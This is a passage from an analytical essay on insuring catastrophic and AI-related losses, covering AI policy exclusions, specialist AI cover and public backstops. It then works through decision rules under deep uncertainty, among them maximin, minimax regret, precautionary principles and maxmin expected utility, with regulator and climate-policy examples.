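Governments have often taken over the highest layers of loss. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) describes three cases. The US Price-Anderson Act of 1957 provided a federal backstop for nuclear accidents after private insurers refused to cover them alone. Britain created Pool Re in 1993 after IRA bombs led reinsurers, the companies that insure insurers, to stop covering terrorism. The United States created a similar backstop for terrorism in 2002.

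### Why pooling can fail

Insurers normally reduce risk by combining many independent losses. This works badly when the tail is fat enough, because a very large total then usually comes from one enormous loss. Suppose that n insurers share n independent losses equally. Each insurer is exposed to n possible disasters but pays only 1/n of each. For the simple power law, the chance that its share exceeds a large amount v is roughly

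n · (nv)^(−a) = n^(1−a) · v^(−a).

An insurer that keeps one whole risk with tail index a has a v^(−a) chance of losing more than a large amount v. If ten insurers instead split ten such independent risks equally, each insurer's chance of an extreme loss falls to a tenth when the tail index is 2, stays the same when it is 1, and doubles when it is 0.7.

Every real insurer's losses are capped, at least by its capital. With a cap, a large enough pool again lowers the chance of a large loss, but a small pool can raise it. If the tail index is 0.7 and each loss is capped at 1,000, an insurer with one risk has a 6.5% chance of losing more than 50. If ten such insurers share their risks equally, each one's chance rises to more than 12%. With 100 insurers it falls to about 2%, and with 1,000 it is negligible.

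Ibragimov, Jaffee and Walden, in *Nondiversification traps in catastrophe insurance markets*, show how fat-tailed losses and limited liability can stop a market from forming. In their model, insurers may refuse to offer catastrophe cover or join a reinsurance market even when the industry has enough capacity to share the risk fully. No insurer gains by taking the first few steps towards a large pool, so a central agency may have to coordinate them.

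Their model helps explain why insurers might refuse catastrophe risks altogether, but there are other explanations. *The market for catastrophe risk* found that most insurers bought relatively little reinsurance against the largest events, even though theory suggests it is most valuable for those events, and that premiums were high relative to expected losses. The paper compared eight explanations and favoured restrictions on the supply of capital. Lakdawalla and Zanjani also describe high prices and an uneven spread of risk among insurers as a puzzle for the standard theory.

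### Prices when the probability is unknown

Kunreuther, Hogarth and Meszaros (1993), in *Insurer Ambiguity and Market Failure*, surveyed actuaries, underwriters and reinsurers about the premiums they would set. All three groups disliked ambiguous probabilities, like the people who preferred the urn with a known mix of balls. Worry about insolvency also seemed to influence their prices.

In *Is Imprecise Knowledge Better than Conflicting Expertise?*, Cabantous, Hilton and colleagues (2011) distinguished two kinds of ambiguity. Either experts agreed on a range of probabilities, or each group of experts gave a precise figure but the figures differed. US insurers charged more in both cases than when the probability was known. They tended to charge most for flood and hurricane coverage when experts disagreed, but most for house fire coverage when experts agreed on a range.

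It can be reasonable for an insurer to charge more when it is unsure of the probability of a claim, because selling more policies does not average out an error that affects all of them. Suppose an insurer sells 1,000 independent policies, each with a 1% chance of a claim. It can expect about ten claims, and will rarely receive more than 17. If the chance is instead equally likely to be 0.1% or 1.9% for all the policies, the expected number is still ten, but the insurer will probably receive either about one claim or about 19.

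### AI exclusions and AI cover

The probability of losses from AI is unknown, and those losses may strike many policyholders at once. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, gives the example of a badly calibrated AI inspection system that passes an entire faulty production run, turning one bad unit into thousands of identical claims. Allen reports a similar worry from Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon, who says insurers cannot afford a mistake by one AI provider that causes 1,000 or 10,000 losses. Reinsurers cannot diversify such losses away because all the policyholders depend on the same model.

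Until recently, most business policies did not mention AI, and insurers covered many AI losses that they had not priced. Lawyers call this "silent AI". In January 2026, the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which drafts standard US policy wording, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) lists three. The broadest excludes bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury arising out of generative AI from a company's general liability policy. Another excludes only personal and advertising injury, and the third applies to separate cover for products and completed work.

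By September 2026, more than 60 insurance groups had filed to use AI exclusions, according to Allen, and state regulators had approved over 80% of insurers' requests. Some exclusions are broader than the ISO wording. W.R. Berkley's applies to any "actual or alleged use" of AI, so a claimant's accusation alone could remove cover.

An insurer that obtains permission to use an exclusion won't necessarily use it. AIG, for example, obtained permission but said it had no current plans to use the exclusion. But Rosanes (2026), in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, reported 2,369 records of generative AI exclusions already in force in August, with no replacement available from insurers in the state-regulated "admitted" market.

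Some insurers still cover AI losses. *The End of 'Silent AI'?*, a market survey by the law firm Fenwick, describes cyber policies as the most stable source of AI cover, while some policies for directors' and employers' liability now have "absolute" AI exclusions. Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates* reports that some British insurers are writing AI cover into their policies explicitly.

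Specialist insurers also sell AI cover, but with low limits. Armilla offers up to $25 million per customer, and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) up to $50 million. Munich Re's narrower contract pays if an AI system's measured performance falls below an agreed level. The rise of specialists fits a prediction in Ibragimov, Jaffee and Walden's *Equilibrium with Monoline and Multiline Structures* that single-line insurers will serve markets whose risks are few, asymmetric or correlated.

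The largest developers need far more cover than this. In *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, Sellers (2026) writes that OpenAI reportedly has up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, and that Anthropic's insurance did not fully pay for its $1.5 billion copyright settlement. In the filing, from October 2026, Anthropic also discloses promises to compensate others with no cap on the amount. Anthropic says even the whole insurance industry may lack the capacity or expertise to cover a severe AI incident, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026).

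Low limits partly reflect how little insurers know. Allen cites a test by the Geneva Association, an insurance think tank, in which generative AI failed three of nine criteria for insurability outright, including those on the largest possible loss and on insurers' ability to see what their customers are doing. Losses from false AI content have ranged from 812 Canadian dollars, for an airline's chatbot, to $25 million, for a deepfake fraud. The reinsurance broker Gallagher Re says that insurers of frontier models have to "price uncertainty rather than risk", which matches Knight's distinction between unknown and known probabilities.

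Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey, two insurance law scholars, think concerns about insurability will prove exaggerated. They note that insurers already pay some AI claims under existing policies, and they expect a dedicated market to develop as it did for cyber insurance. But cyber insurance took about two decades to mature, and by then insurers had years of data on breaches. The prediction may well be right for ordinary AI errors, which will produce such data, but it is much less convincing for a catastrophe that nobody can observe repeatedly.

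For now, customers bear much of any loss that exceeds the available insurance. OpenAI's standard terms generally limit its liability to what the customer paid in the previous 12 months, although it separately protects customers against some intellectual property claims. People who have no contract with a developer may have to sue, and can recover only what the developer or its insurer can pay.

Allen recommends a public backstop for larger losses, modelled on nuclear insurance. AIUC and its co-authors sketch a version in which each developer would cover about $500 million privately, the industry would jointly fund the next layer, in the low tens of billions, and the government would cover losses above that. The law would have to define in advance which events qualify. After the NotPetya cyberattack of 2017, the drug company Merck and its insurers spent years in court over whether an exclusion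 for acts of war applied to Merck's loss of roughly $1.4 billion.

A backstop can only pay survivors, so insurance could help with extinction only beforehand, by charging reckless developers more or refusing to cover them. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio wants compulsory liability insurance partly for this reason. But experience with cyber insurance is discouraging. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff found that insurers competed on price and breadth of coverage, enforced their security requirements inconsistently, and routinely reimbursed ransoms, which may have helped finance further attacks.

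## Minimax regret and maximin

An insurer has to use a probability to set a premium, even when it does not know the true one. Two decision rules from statistics, *maximin* and *minimax regret*, do not need probabilities. Abraham Wald studied maximin in a 1950 book, and L. J. Savage suggested minimax regret in his 1951 review of that book.

To apply maximin, the decision maker finds the worst payoff of each act and chooses the act whose worst payoff is best. With acts c, states s and payoffs w(c, s), the rule is

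max over c of [min over s of w(c, s)].

As Dominitz and Manski tell it, Savage objected that considering only the worst states is too pessimistic. Minimax regret starts instead from the best payoff available in each state. An act's *regret* in that state is the amount by which it falls short of this best payoff. The decision maker finds the largest regret of each act and chooses the act whose largest regret is smallest:

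min over c of {max over s of [(max over d of w(d, s)) − w(c, s)]}.

The regulator's table gives these results:

| Act | Worst payoff | Regret if safe | Regret if dangerous | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed | −L | 0 | L | L |
| Safeguards | −L/10 | 3 | L/10 | L/10, but at least 3 |
| Stop | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |

Under maximin, the regulator chooses Stop for any L above zero. It would give up a gain of 10 to avoid a possible loss of 0.01, which is the kind of pessimism Savage meant. Under minimax regret, it chooses Proceed if L is below 3, Safeguards if L is between 3 and 100, and Stop if L is above 100.

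*Forming COVID-19 Policy Under Uncertainty* (2020) points out that the two rules agree only in special cases. The base case is one of them, because both rules lead to Stop at L = 1,000. They would still lead to Stop if the regulator learned that the chance of danger was one in a billion, since neither rule uses probabilities.

In return, the regulator needs to know very little about L. Once it accepts that the loss could exceed 100, minimax regret selects Stop, whatever the shape of the tail and whether the loss is capped at 1,000, capped at a trillion, or unlimited.

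Disasters that no policy can affect also don't change which act minimax regret selects. Suppose an asteroid might strike and cause a loss of a million under all three acts. Each act then has the same worst payoff, so maximin can no longer rank them. Regret in the asteroid state is zero for every act, so the minimax regret choice is the same as before. This fits Nordhaus's argument that unpreventable strikes should not affect the choice of policy.

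### When stopping could also lead to disaster

So far, the regulator can avoid all danger by choosing Stop. But the technology might be needed to avert some other disaster, such as a pandemic. In that third state, Stop leads to a loss of M, while Proceed and Safeguards still pay 10 and 7. With L = 1,000 and M = 200, the table becomes:

| Act | Safe | Dangerous | Needed | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
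| Proceed | +10 | −1,000 | +10 | 1,000 |
| Safeguards | +7 | −100 | +7 | 100 |
| Stop | 0 | 0 | −200 | 210 |

Safeguards now has the smallest maximum regret and the highest worst-case payoff, so the regulator chooses it under both minimax regret and maximin. At L = 1,000, the regulator switches from Stop to Safeguards when M passes 90 under minimax regret and 100 under maximin.

If L has no limit but M does, Stop is the only act with limited regret, so under minimax regret the regulator should choose it however large M is. If both are unlimited, every act has unlimited regret, so minimax regret gives no answer, and neither does maximin.

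A floor under utility makes the regrets finite again but helps only a little. If no loss can count for more than B, the largest regrets approach B for Proceed, B for Safeguards and B + 10 for Stop. The regulator can then reject Stop, but only because of the ordinary gain of 10, and it has no reason to prefer Safeguards to Proceed.

The regulator would do better to compare the two losses. Suppose that it cannot put an upper limit on either loss but is confident that M could be at least a tenth as large as L. If L is capped at any value K above 30, the largest regret is K/10 under Safeguards and at least K/10 + 10 under Stop. Safeguards is therefore better than Stop at every such cap, and it is always better than Proceed, so the regulator does not need to know the cap.

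The third state changed the decision because it was on the list, regardless of how plausible it was. Under these rules, the choice of states therefore has much of the influence that probabilities have under expected utility. Dominitz and Manski note that a list that is too short makes some acts look dominated when they are not, while with one that is too long, the decision maker discards credible information and keeps acts that should be dropped.

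### Treating each probability as a state

The regulator also knows that p lies between 0.1% and 10%, which neither rule has used yet. A medical example in Dominitz and Manski shows how minimax regret can use such a range. A doctor must either monitor a patient or treat aggressively, and knows only that the probability of illness lies between two values. Each probability in the range counts as a state, and an act's payoff in that state is its expected payoff at that probability.

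Suppose that health is worth 1 and untreated illness 0, and that aggressive treatment always gives 0.8 because of its side effects. Treatment is then better when the probability of illness is above 20%. If that probability could be anywhere from 10% to 50%, monitoring could be worse than treatment by up to 0.3, and treatment worse than monitoring by up to 0.1, so under minimax regret the doctor should treat. In this simple case, the rule amounts to checking whether the midpoint of the range, here 30%, is above the 20% threshold.

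The same method changes the regulator's decision in the base case, with the original two states and L = 1,000:

| Act | Expected value at p = 0.1% | Expected value at p = 10% | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed | 8.99 | −91 | 91 |
| Safeguards | 6.89 | −3.7 | 3.7 |
| Stop | 0 | 0 | 8.99 |

Safeguards is now the best choice until L reaches about 1,480. When the states were "safe" and "dangerous", the regulator switched to Stop at L = 100. The range makes the rule much less cautious because the regulator no longer has to act as if disaster were certain in the worst state.

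This version depends heavily on the ends of the range. If p could be as high as 20%, the largest regret under Safeguards would rise to 14.4, and the regulator would choose Stop again, even if almost all the evidence pointed to values near 1%.

### An option that nobody chooses

Under expected utility or maximin, each act's score depends only on its own payoffs. Regret also depends on the other acts available, and this can produce odd results. Consider three acts and two states:

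| Act | State 1 | State 2 | Largest regret with only A and B | Largest regret with all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 5 | 8 |
| B | 4 | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| C | −5 | 8 | not available | 15 |

Minimax regret selects A when only A and B are available, and also when only A and C are available. When all three acts are available, it selects B, because adding C raises the best payoff in state 2 from 5 to 8 and so increases A's regret in that state.

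This *menu dependence* also affects the regulator. Suppose L is 80 and the states are again "safe" and "dangerous". The largest regret is 8 under Safeguards and 10 under Stop, so the regulator chooses Safeguards. If a new law then forbids uncontrolled release, Proceed is no longer an option, and the best available payoff from a safe technology falls from 10 to 7. The largest regret under Stop falls to 7, while under Safeguards it remains 8, so the regulator switches to Stop. A developer that wants Safeguards therefore has a reason to keep Proceed on the list, even if it knows the regulator will never choose that option.

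A defender of the rule can reply that regret *should* depend on what was available. Someone who chose A and ended up in state 2 missed a payoff of 8 if C was an option, but only 5 if it was not. Dominitz and Manski's general approach supports this reply, because they want decision theory to help people do well in the choices they actually face and don't treat consistency across hypothetical choices as a virtue in itself.

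The reply is reasonable when the facts determine which options exist, but less convincing when interested parties help draw up the list, because adding C provides no information about how A or B would turn out.

### Regret and carbon taxes

Weitzman's dismal theorem cast doubt on using expected utility for climate policy but didn't provide another rule. Anthoff and Tol (2010), in *Climate Policy under Fat-Tailed Risk*, tried several alternatives, including minimax regret, in the computer model FUND. The model divides the world into 16 regions and simulates their economies and climate up to 3000. It has almost 900 uncertain parameters. Anthoff and Tol gave each a probability distribution, often based on expert guesses, and ran the model with 10,000 random sets of values. They used logarithmic utility.

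Some combinations of parameters produced a catastrophe, although the researchers had not built one into the model. Average welfare was still drifting up and down after more than 9,000 runs, which they took as evidence of a fat tail.

Anthoff and Tol then tested initial carbon taxes from $0 to $500 per tonne of carbon, in steps of $10, each with the same 10,000 sets of parameters. For each set, they found the best tax and calculated the regret of all the others. They could not identify a true maximum regret, because a further run might always produce a larger one, so they looked for the tax that minimised a chosen percentile of regret.

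| What the tax optimises | Best initial tax per tonne of carbon |
|---|---|
| Average welfare | $120 |
| 50th or 75th percentile of regret | $100 |
| 90th percentile | $140 |
| 95th, 99th or 99.5th percentile | $170 |
| 99.9th percentile | $100 |

The range of $100 to $170 is equivalent to about $27 to $46 per tonne of carbon dioxide. The last row is the least reliable because only about ten of the 10,000 runs lie beyond the 99.9th percentile.

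The best taxes are moderate because a very high tax can itself cause a disaster. In the model, a tax of $500 slows economic growth so much that very low welfare becomes more likely than with a tax of $50. Anthoff and Tol conclude that climate policy, like climate change, can be dangerous, and that a fat tail does not justify an arbitrarily high tax.

Their results support that conclusion within FUND, but they do not test a rule that works without probabilities. A percentile of regret is defined only if every set of parameters has a probability, and most of those probabilities were guesses. Even the 99.9th percentile does not depend on how large the regrets beyond it are, and the most extreme cases produce the infinite result in Weitzman's theorem.

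Anthoff and Tol also worry that regret measures how much a policy could have improved matters, not how bad they are. If utility has a floor, people may be close to it under every policy in the worst states. All policies then have little regret in those states, so the rule gives most weight to less terrible states where policy makes more difference. Anthoff and Tol think that a small improvement in a disastrous state may be worth more than a larger one elsewhere. This seems to be an objection to the floor more than to regret. If a small improvement for desperate people is very valuable, the utility function should already count it as a large gain.

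They also tried directly minimising the risk in the bad tail of welfare. The best tax then ranged from $20 to $330, depending on where they set the start of the tail.

More recent work favours stricter policy. Rennels, Errickson and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions*, find that a planner who wants to avoid regret should cut emissions faster than one who maximises the expected outcome. The main reason is that, given the uncertainty about economic growth and climate damage, a policy that is too weak can do much more harm than one that is too strict. Anthoff, a co-author, had found a difference in the same direction in 2010 for percentiles from the 90th to the 99.5th.

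### Climate policy without probabilities

In *Addressing Partial Identification in Climate Modeling and Policy Analysis* (2021), Charles Manski, Alan Sanstad and Stephen DeCanio use minimax regret in its original form. Climate scientists often average the forecasts of several models, but nobody has found a generally accepted way to weight them. Manski, Sanstad and DeCanio propose treating each model as a possible state, without weights. They used six well-known climate models and compared six policies, each of which would be best if one of the models were correct.

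*Minimax-Regret Climate Policy With Deep Uncertainty in Climate Modeling and Intergenerational Discounting* (DeCanio, Manski and Sanstad, 2022) added uncertainty about the *discount rate*, the yearly rate at which future costs are given less weight. It combined the six climate models with seven rates from 1% to 7% to give 42 states. Its 43 policies were the best policy for each state and a policy of doing nothing.

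In every state, the planner wants to minimise the discounted sum of two costs. The cost of cutting emissions rises with the square of the cut, and the damage from warming rises with the square of the temperature increase. Warming is proportional to total emissions, and the same emissions cause about 55% more warming in the most sensitive climate model than in the least sensitive.

With middle values for both costs, minimax regret selects a policy designed for a 2% discount rate. The next table compares it with other policies designed for the same climate model.

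| Policy | Largest regret |
|---|---|
| Best for a 1% rate | 0.51 |
| Best for a 2% rate | 0.27 |
| Best for a 3% rate | 0.92 |
| Best for a 7% rate | 5.1 |
| No cuts in emissions | 44 |

A planner who uses a 7% discount rate when 1% is right does far more harm than one who makes the opposite mistake, because the damage lasts for centuries and nearly all of it counts at a low rate. The rule therefore favours a low rate, and selected 2% for all nine combinations of costs and damages that DeCanio and colleagues tried. In seven of the nine, the chosen policy keeps warming below 2°C even if the most sensitive climate model is correct.

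Adding more policies to the list could not change these regrets, because the list already contains the best policy for every state. The study therefore avoids the menu problem in the example with A, B and C, but its result still depends on the choice of states. The largest regrets of weak policies occur at the lowest discount rate, so adding a rate of 0.5% would probably lead to a stricter policy. The study could not include a rate of zero because the model has no solution at that rate.

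DeCanio and colleagues also use regret to handle disagreements about values. The discount rate depends partly on how fast the economy will grow, but also on how much weight the planner gives to future generations, which no experiment can settle. If each rate represents the view of some part of the public, minimax regret limits how far the policy can fall short of what any of these groups would consider best. That could make the policy an acceptable compromise, but only among people whose discount rates the analysis includes.

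*Climate Policies Under Climate Model Uncertainty*, by Rezai and van der Ploeg, compares maximin and minimax regret using the temperature equations of three standard models and a fourth based on President Trump's scepticism. If warming does little damage in the sceptic's model, no policy has its worst result there, so that model doesn't affect the maximin choice. Minimax regret still takes it into account, because a planner who pays for strict emissions cuts will regret the expense if the sceptic is right.

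Manski (2026), in *Credible Climate Planning Under Uncertainty*, still recommends minimax regret for climate policy, partly because it avoids what he calls the extreme conservatism of maximin. He lists several uncertainties that the earlier studies left out, including future emissions without policy and the shapes of the cost and damage functions. He also follows the usual practice of measuring welfare by world output, which he considers unfortunate because it ignores how that output is distributed.

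### States that belong only partly

Under ordinary minimax regret, a state on the list has full influence and a state off the list has none. In November 2026, Dominitz and Manski proposed a middle way. The decision maker gives each state a *degree of membership* between 0 and 1, an idea they take from the mathematics of fuzzy sets, and multiplies the regret in each state by this number. The rule becomes

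min over c of {max over s of [μ(s) · regret of c in s]},

where μ(s) is the degree of membership of state s. These numbers, unlike probabilities, do not have to add up to one. A regulator can take a new danger more seriously without having to take anything else less seriously.

For example, suppose the "safe" state has a membership of 1 and the "dangerous" state has a membership of μ. At L = 1,000, the largest weighted regrets are 1,000μ for Proceed, the larger of 100μ and 3 for Safeguards, and 10 for Stop. The regulator should choose Proceed if μ is below 0.3%, Safeguards if μ is between 0.3% and 10%, and Stop if μ is above 10%.

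Expected value gave almost the same thresholds for p, 0.33% and 6.5%. Membership and probability are different concepts, but they have much the same effect in this table, and a regulator who can't choose between probabilities of 1% and 10% may find it just as hard to choose a membership. Dominitz and Manski consider it an open question whether real decision makers will find the idea useful, and plan to study how decision makers would choose the numbers.

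Weighting works less well with maximin. If all payoffs are positive, a state with zero membership has a weighted payoff of zero, which is lower than any other. An impossible state then gives every act a score of zero, and all acts tie. Regret avoids this because zero regret always means the act was the best available, whereas the zero point of a payoff scale is often arbitrary.

Dominitz and Manski's second criticism of weighted maximin is that giving more weight to a state can make the decision maker abandon an act that is best in that state, which should not happen. This problem can arise with gains. Their example, however, assumes that all payoffs are losses, and then it cannot arise, because the extra weight makes the other acts' results in that state at least as bad as the chosen act's. Weighted maximin therefore passes both tests when every outcome is a loss.

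### Limits on surprise

Dominitz and Manski also give a degree of membership to the *residual state*, their catch-all for everything unlisted. The decision maker may be able to put an upper bound on how much better one act could do than another in that state. The largest possible regret there, multiplied by the state's degree of membership, then enters the calculation like any other regret.

Suppose that L is 50, so the largest regrets are 50 for Proceed, 5 for Safeguards and 10 for Stop. The regulator adds a residual state with a membership of 0.2 and assumes that Stop would do at least as well there as the other acts and could do up to 100 better. The weighted regret of Safeguards rises to 0.2 × 100 = 20, while the largest regret of Stop stays at 10. The regulator therefore switches from Safeguards to Stop. It would have kept Safeguards if the possible advantage of Stop had been less than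 50.

Dominitz and Manski use a model of this kind to represent the precautionary principle, under which people favour a well-understood option over one that might bring unpleasant surprises. The result depends on assuming that surprises would be worse for the less cautious acts. If Stop could also do up to 100 worse than the other acts in the residual state, its weighted regret would also rise to 20, and the regulator would have no reason to prefer it to Safeguards. With no limit on surprises in either direction, the rule again gives no answer.

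They admit that their argument applies to Manski's own climate studies, which may have been too optimistic. They suggest adding a residual state in which every policy does worse than in any of the states considered. But lowering every policy's payoff by the same amount would not change the regrets, because regret depends only on the differences between payoffs. The recommended policy would become stricter only if unforeseen climate damage also increased the advantage of cutting emissions quickly over cutting them gradually.

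## Precautionary rules

Dominitz and Manski's residual state is a recent attempt to formalise the *precautionary principle*, which governments have written into environmental agreements since the 1980s. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* sums up the idea as "better safe than sorry". It traces the principle partly to cases like asbestos, where regulators waited for proof of harm, often until it was too late to prevent severe damage.

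### Damage, evidence and response

The philosopher Neil Manson found the same three parts in every version of the precautionary principle. The *damage threshold* is how bad the possible harm must be, the *evidence threshold* is how well supported the threat must be, and the *response* is the action to take when a threat meets both thresholds. These parts differ between two well-known versions.

| | Rio Declaration (1992) | Wingspread Statement (1998) |
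|---|---|---|
| Damage threshold | Serious or irreversible environmental damage | Harm to human health or the environment |
| Evidence threshold | A threat, even without full scientific certainty | A threat, even if cause and effect are not fully established |
| Response | Do not use uncertainty to postpone cost-effective measures | Take precautions, and make the activity's proponent bear the burden of proof |

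The Rio version is weak because it rules out one reason for delay but does not select a measure. The regulator could not defend Proceed by citing uncertainty about p, but could still argue that safeguards cost too much.

The Wingspread version is stronger. Read strictly, it requires the regulator to choose Stop until the developer shows that the technology is safe. Suppose this means showing, with 95% confidence, that fewer than one in 1,000 technologies of this kind are dangerous. The developer would need a record of about 3,000 comparable technologies, none of them dangerous. A genuinely new technology has no such record, so the strict reading effectively bans it.

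### When every option is dangerous

Critics say that weak versions of the precautionary principle are trivial, because no reasonable person demands complete certainty before taking precautions. They say that strong versions are self-defeating, because they both require and forbid a precaution that could itself cause serious harm. Steel calls this the dilemma objection in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*.

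*Catastrophic risk, uncertainty, and agency analysis* (Phillips-Robins 2022) gives several examples of measures that could either reduce or increase catastrophic risk. Research on new pathogens might help to stop the next pandemic or might start it. Missile defences might make nuclear war less deadly or might set off an escalation. The regulator has the same problem if the technology might be needed to avert another disaster. With that possibility included as a third state, the worst losses in the earlier example were 1,000 under Proceed, 100 under Safeguards and 200 under Stop. A rule against any act that could lose 50 or more forbids all three.

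Steel considers several replies inadequate. Requiring a minimum of evidence before the principle applies does not help if the evidence that the precaution would cause harm also meets that minimum. Per Sandin replies that each use of the principle concerns one particular danger, so a surgeon who prescribes antibiotics as a precaution is guarding against infection and not against resistant bacteria. Steel answers that nobody has a good reason to leave resistance out of the decision. A third reply is that the duty not to cause harm outweighs the duty to prevent it. But passing a regulation is itself an action, so this reply counts against regulations that might cause harm.

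His own solution makes precise the common idea that a precaution should be proportional to the threat. He divides proportionality into two requirements. *Consistency* means that the version of the principle used to justify a precaution must not also forbid it. *Efficiency* means choosing less costly precautions among those that pass this test.

In the three-state example, a damage threshold of 150 rules out Proceed and Stop but allows Safeguards. A threshold of 250 allows both Safeguards and Stop, and efficiency favours Safeguards because its loss is 3 if the technology is safe, compared with 10 for Stop. With a threshold of 50, no act is consistent. Steel would avoid that version because he holds that uncertainty should not lead to paralysis.

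This answers the objection when some act has a tolerable worst case. If the losses from release and from prohibition are both unlimited, the possible losses from every act exceed any damage threshold, and the acts can be distinguished only by the evidence. The regulator could consistently choose Stop if it had evidence that the technology might be dangerous and none that it might be needed. If the evidence for both is equally good, proportionality does not determine which act to choose.

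According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Steel also makes a historical argument for precaution. He found that slow responses to emerging hazards had often caused serious and lasting harm. Many supposed cases of excessive precaution involved no regulation at all, and most of the others involved mild measures that were fairly easy to reverse, such as a warning label on products containing saccharin. This is good evidence for acting earlier against ordinary environmental and health hazards, but much weaker evidence for banning a major technology, because such a ban is not a mild measure.

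### Gardiner's conditions for maximin

One way to make the response precise is maximin, which chooses the act with the best worst case. But minimax regret can also be considered precautionary, and the two rules can lead to different choices. In an example by Sven Ove Hansson, a lake seems to be dying and scientists disagree about whether adding iron acetate would save it. The lake's death would be a loss of 12, and the treatment's side effects on land animals would be a loss of 5.

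| | Treatment works | Lake recovers anyway | Lake dies anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add iron acetate | −5 | −5 | −17 |
| Do nothing | −12 | 0 | −12 |

Under maximin, people should do nothing, because the worst payoff is then −12 instead of −17. Under minimax regret, they should treat the lake, because the largest regret is then 5 instead of 7. Hansson considers doing nothing the precautionary choice. Others prefer minimax regret because it gives some weight to lost benefits.

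The philosopher Stephen Gardiner defends maximin only under four conditions, three of which he takes from John Rawls:

- Nobody has reliable probabilities for the outcomes.
- The decision makers care little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
- The rejected options have outcomes that they could hardly accept.
- The threats are realistic.

In an example that Sunstein quotes, one option brings either $100 or being shot, and the other brings either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Almost anyone who had no idea of the probabilities would take the second option. Gardiner thinks climate change is a similar case, because the world economy can manage the cost of stabilising emissions. Sunstein disagrees because he expects that following maximin would raise energy prices sharply and increase poverty, so he finds it implausible that governments should care little about the cost.

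Steel objects that the conditions make the decision too easy. When the conditions hold, many rules select the same option as maximin, so the example does not show which rule to use when they fail. The regulator's table supports his objection. If the gains from Proceed and Safeguards were only 0.1 and 0.07, Stop would have the highest expected value at every p in the range, and minimax regret would also select it. With gains of 10 and 7, the rules select different options.

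Catriona McKinnon gives a moral reason for accepting the cost of precautions. In her climate example, taking precautions could at worst waste money, while not taking them could at worst make survival very difficult. She argues that we should not impose conditions on future generations that we could not accept ourselves. This argument is strong when a precaution can do no worse than waste money, but it does not help a regulator whose precaution might also lead to a catastrophe.

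### Judging each act by its worst distribution

Maximin ignores everything the regulator knows about p. *Maxmin expected utility*, which Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler developed in 1989, uses the whole set P of probability distributions that the evidence allows. It calculates each act's expected utility under every distribution and chooses the act whose lowest result is best:

max over c of [min over p in P of EU(c, p)].

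Stewart (2025) explains in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* that this rule has two older rules as special cases. It is ordinary expected utility when P contains only one distribution, and maximin when P contains every possible distribution.

At L = 1,000, the worst expected values in the regulator's table are −91 for Proceed, −3.7 for Safeguards and 0 for Stop, so the regulator should choose Stop. It should choose Proceed if L is below 30 and Safeguards if L is between 30 and 630. This rule is much less cautious than maximin, which selects Stop for any L above zero. But only the upper end of the range for p affects the choice, so evidence that p might be as low as one in a million would not change it.

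Maxmin expected utility can also help when no act removes the danger. Suppose a policy cuts the highest credible probability of a pandemic from 10% to 5%. The policy then raises the lowest expected utility, as long as the loss has a limit and the policy does not cost too much. Phillips-Robins objects that precaution gives no guidance on pandemics because every policy leaves some chance of the worst outcome, but this is true only of maximin in such cases.

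Like Friedman, Phillips-Robins thinks that every decision relies on an implicit probability, so he rejects deep uncertainty in policymaking. But some choices under maxmin expected utility do not match any probability. Suppose a city can build flood defences for either of two climate models. Each specialised design gains 10 if its model is right and loses 5 if the other is right. A flexible design gains 1 in both cases. If the city cannot narrow the probabilities at all, it should choose the flexible design under maxmin expected utility. Yet whatever the probability, one of the specialised designs has an expected gain of at least 2.5. Phillips-Robins could call the flexible choice a mistake, but he could not infer a probability from it.

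If L has no limit, Proceed and Safeguards both have a worst expected value of minus infinity, much as they did under ordinary expected utility. In *Ethics of the scientist qua policy advisor*, Frank (2017) quotes Weitzman's description of his dismal theorem as a very strong "generalized precautionary principle". Frank argues that economists who advise governments have a duty to be honest about uncertainty, so they should not leave catastrophic tails out of their models.

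The economists Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent use a worst case that stays close to a best guess. An imaginary opponent may shift probability towards bad outcomes, but incurs a penalty proportional to *relative entropy*, a measure of how far the new distribution departs from the original. This penalty is too weak when losses have a fat tail. If losses follow the simple power law with an index of 2, moving 1% of the probability to losses above 1,000 adds about 20 to the expected loss and creates a relative entropy of 0.08. Moving it to losses above a million adds about 20,000 and raises the entropy only to 0.22. However heavily entropy is penalised, the opponent gains by moving probability to even larger losses, so the penalised worst case is infinite for any fat-tailed loss without a cap, even one with a finite mean.

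### Weighting the worst and best cases

Farber (2012), in *Uncertainty*, proposes a less pessimistic rule, the *α-precautionary principle*. It gives each act a value of

α · (worst expected utility) + (1 − α) · (best expected utility),

where α, between 0 and 1, represents the decision maker's pessimism. An α of 1 gives maxmin expected utility. Farber likes the rule's simplicity. Officials have to decide only which best case and which worst case are plausible enough to consider, and how pessimistic to be.

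| Act (L = 1,000) | Best expected value | Worst expected value | Chosen when α is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed | 8.99 | −91 | below 2.3% |
| Safeguards | 6.89 | −3.7 | between 2.3% and 65% |
| Stop | 0 | 0 | above 65% |

A regulator who gives equal weight to the best and worst cases, with α at 50%, would therefore choose Safeguards. If L rises to 10,000, Safeguards is best only for α below 6%, and Proceed is never best. If L is unlimited, the rule requires Stop for any positive α. In this table, it requires Stop even when α is zero, because the lowest possible p is 0.1%.

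In the two-state table, choosing α is equivalent to choosing p. An α of 50% gives the same values as p = 5.05%, the midpoint of the range. The rule still requires a number, though α is openly a judgement about attitude and p is supposed to describe the world.

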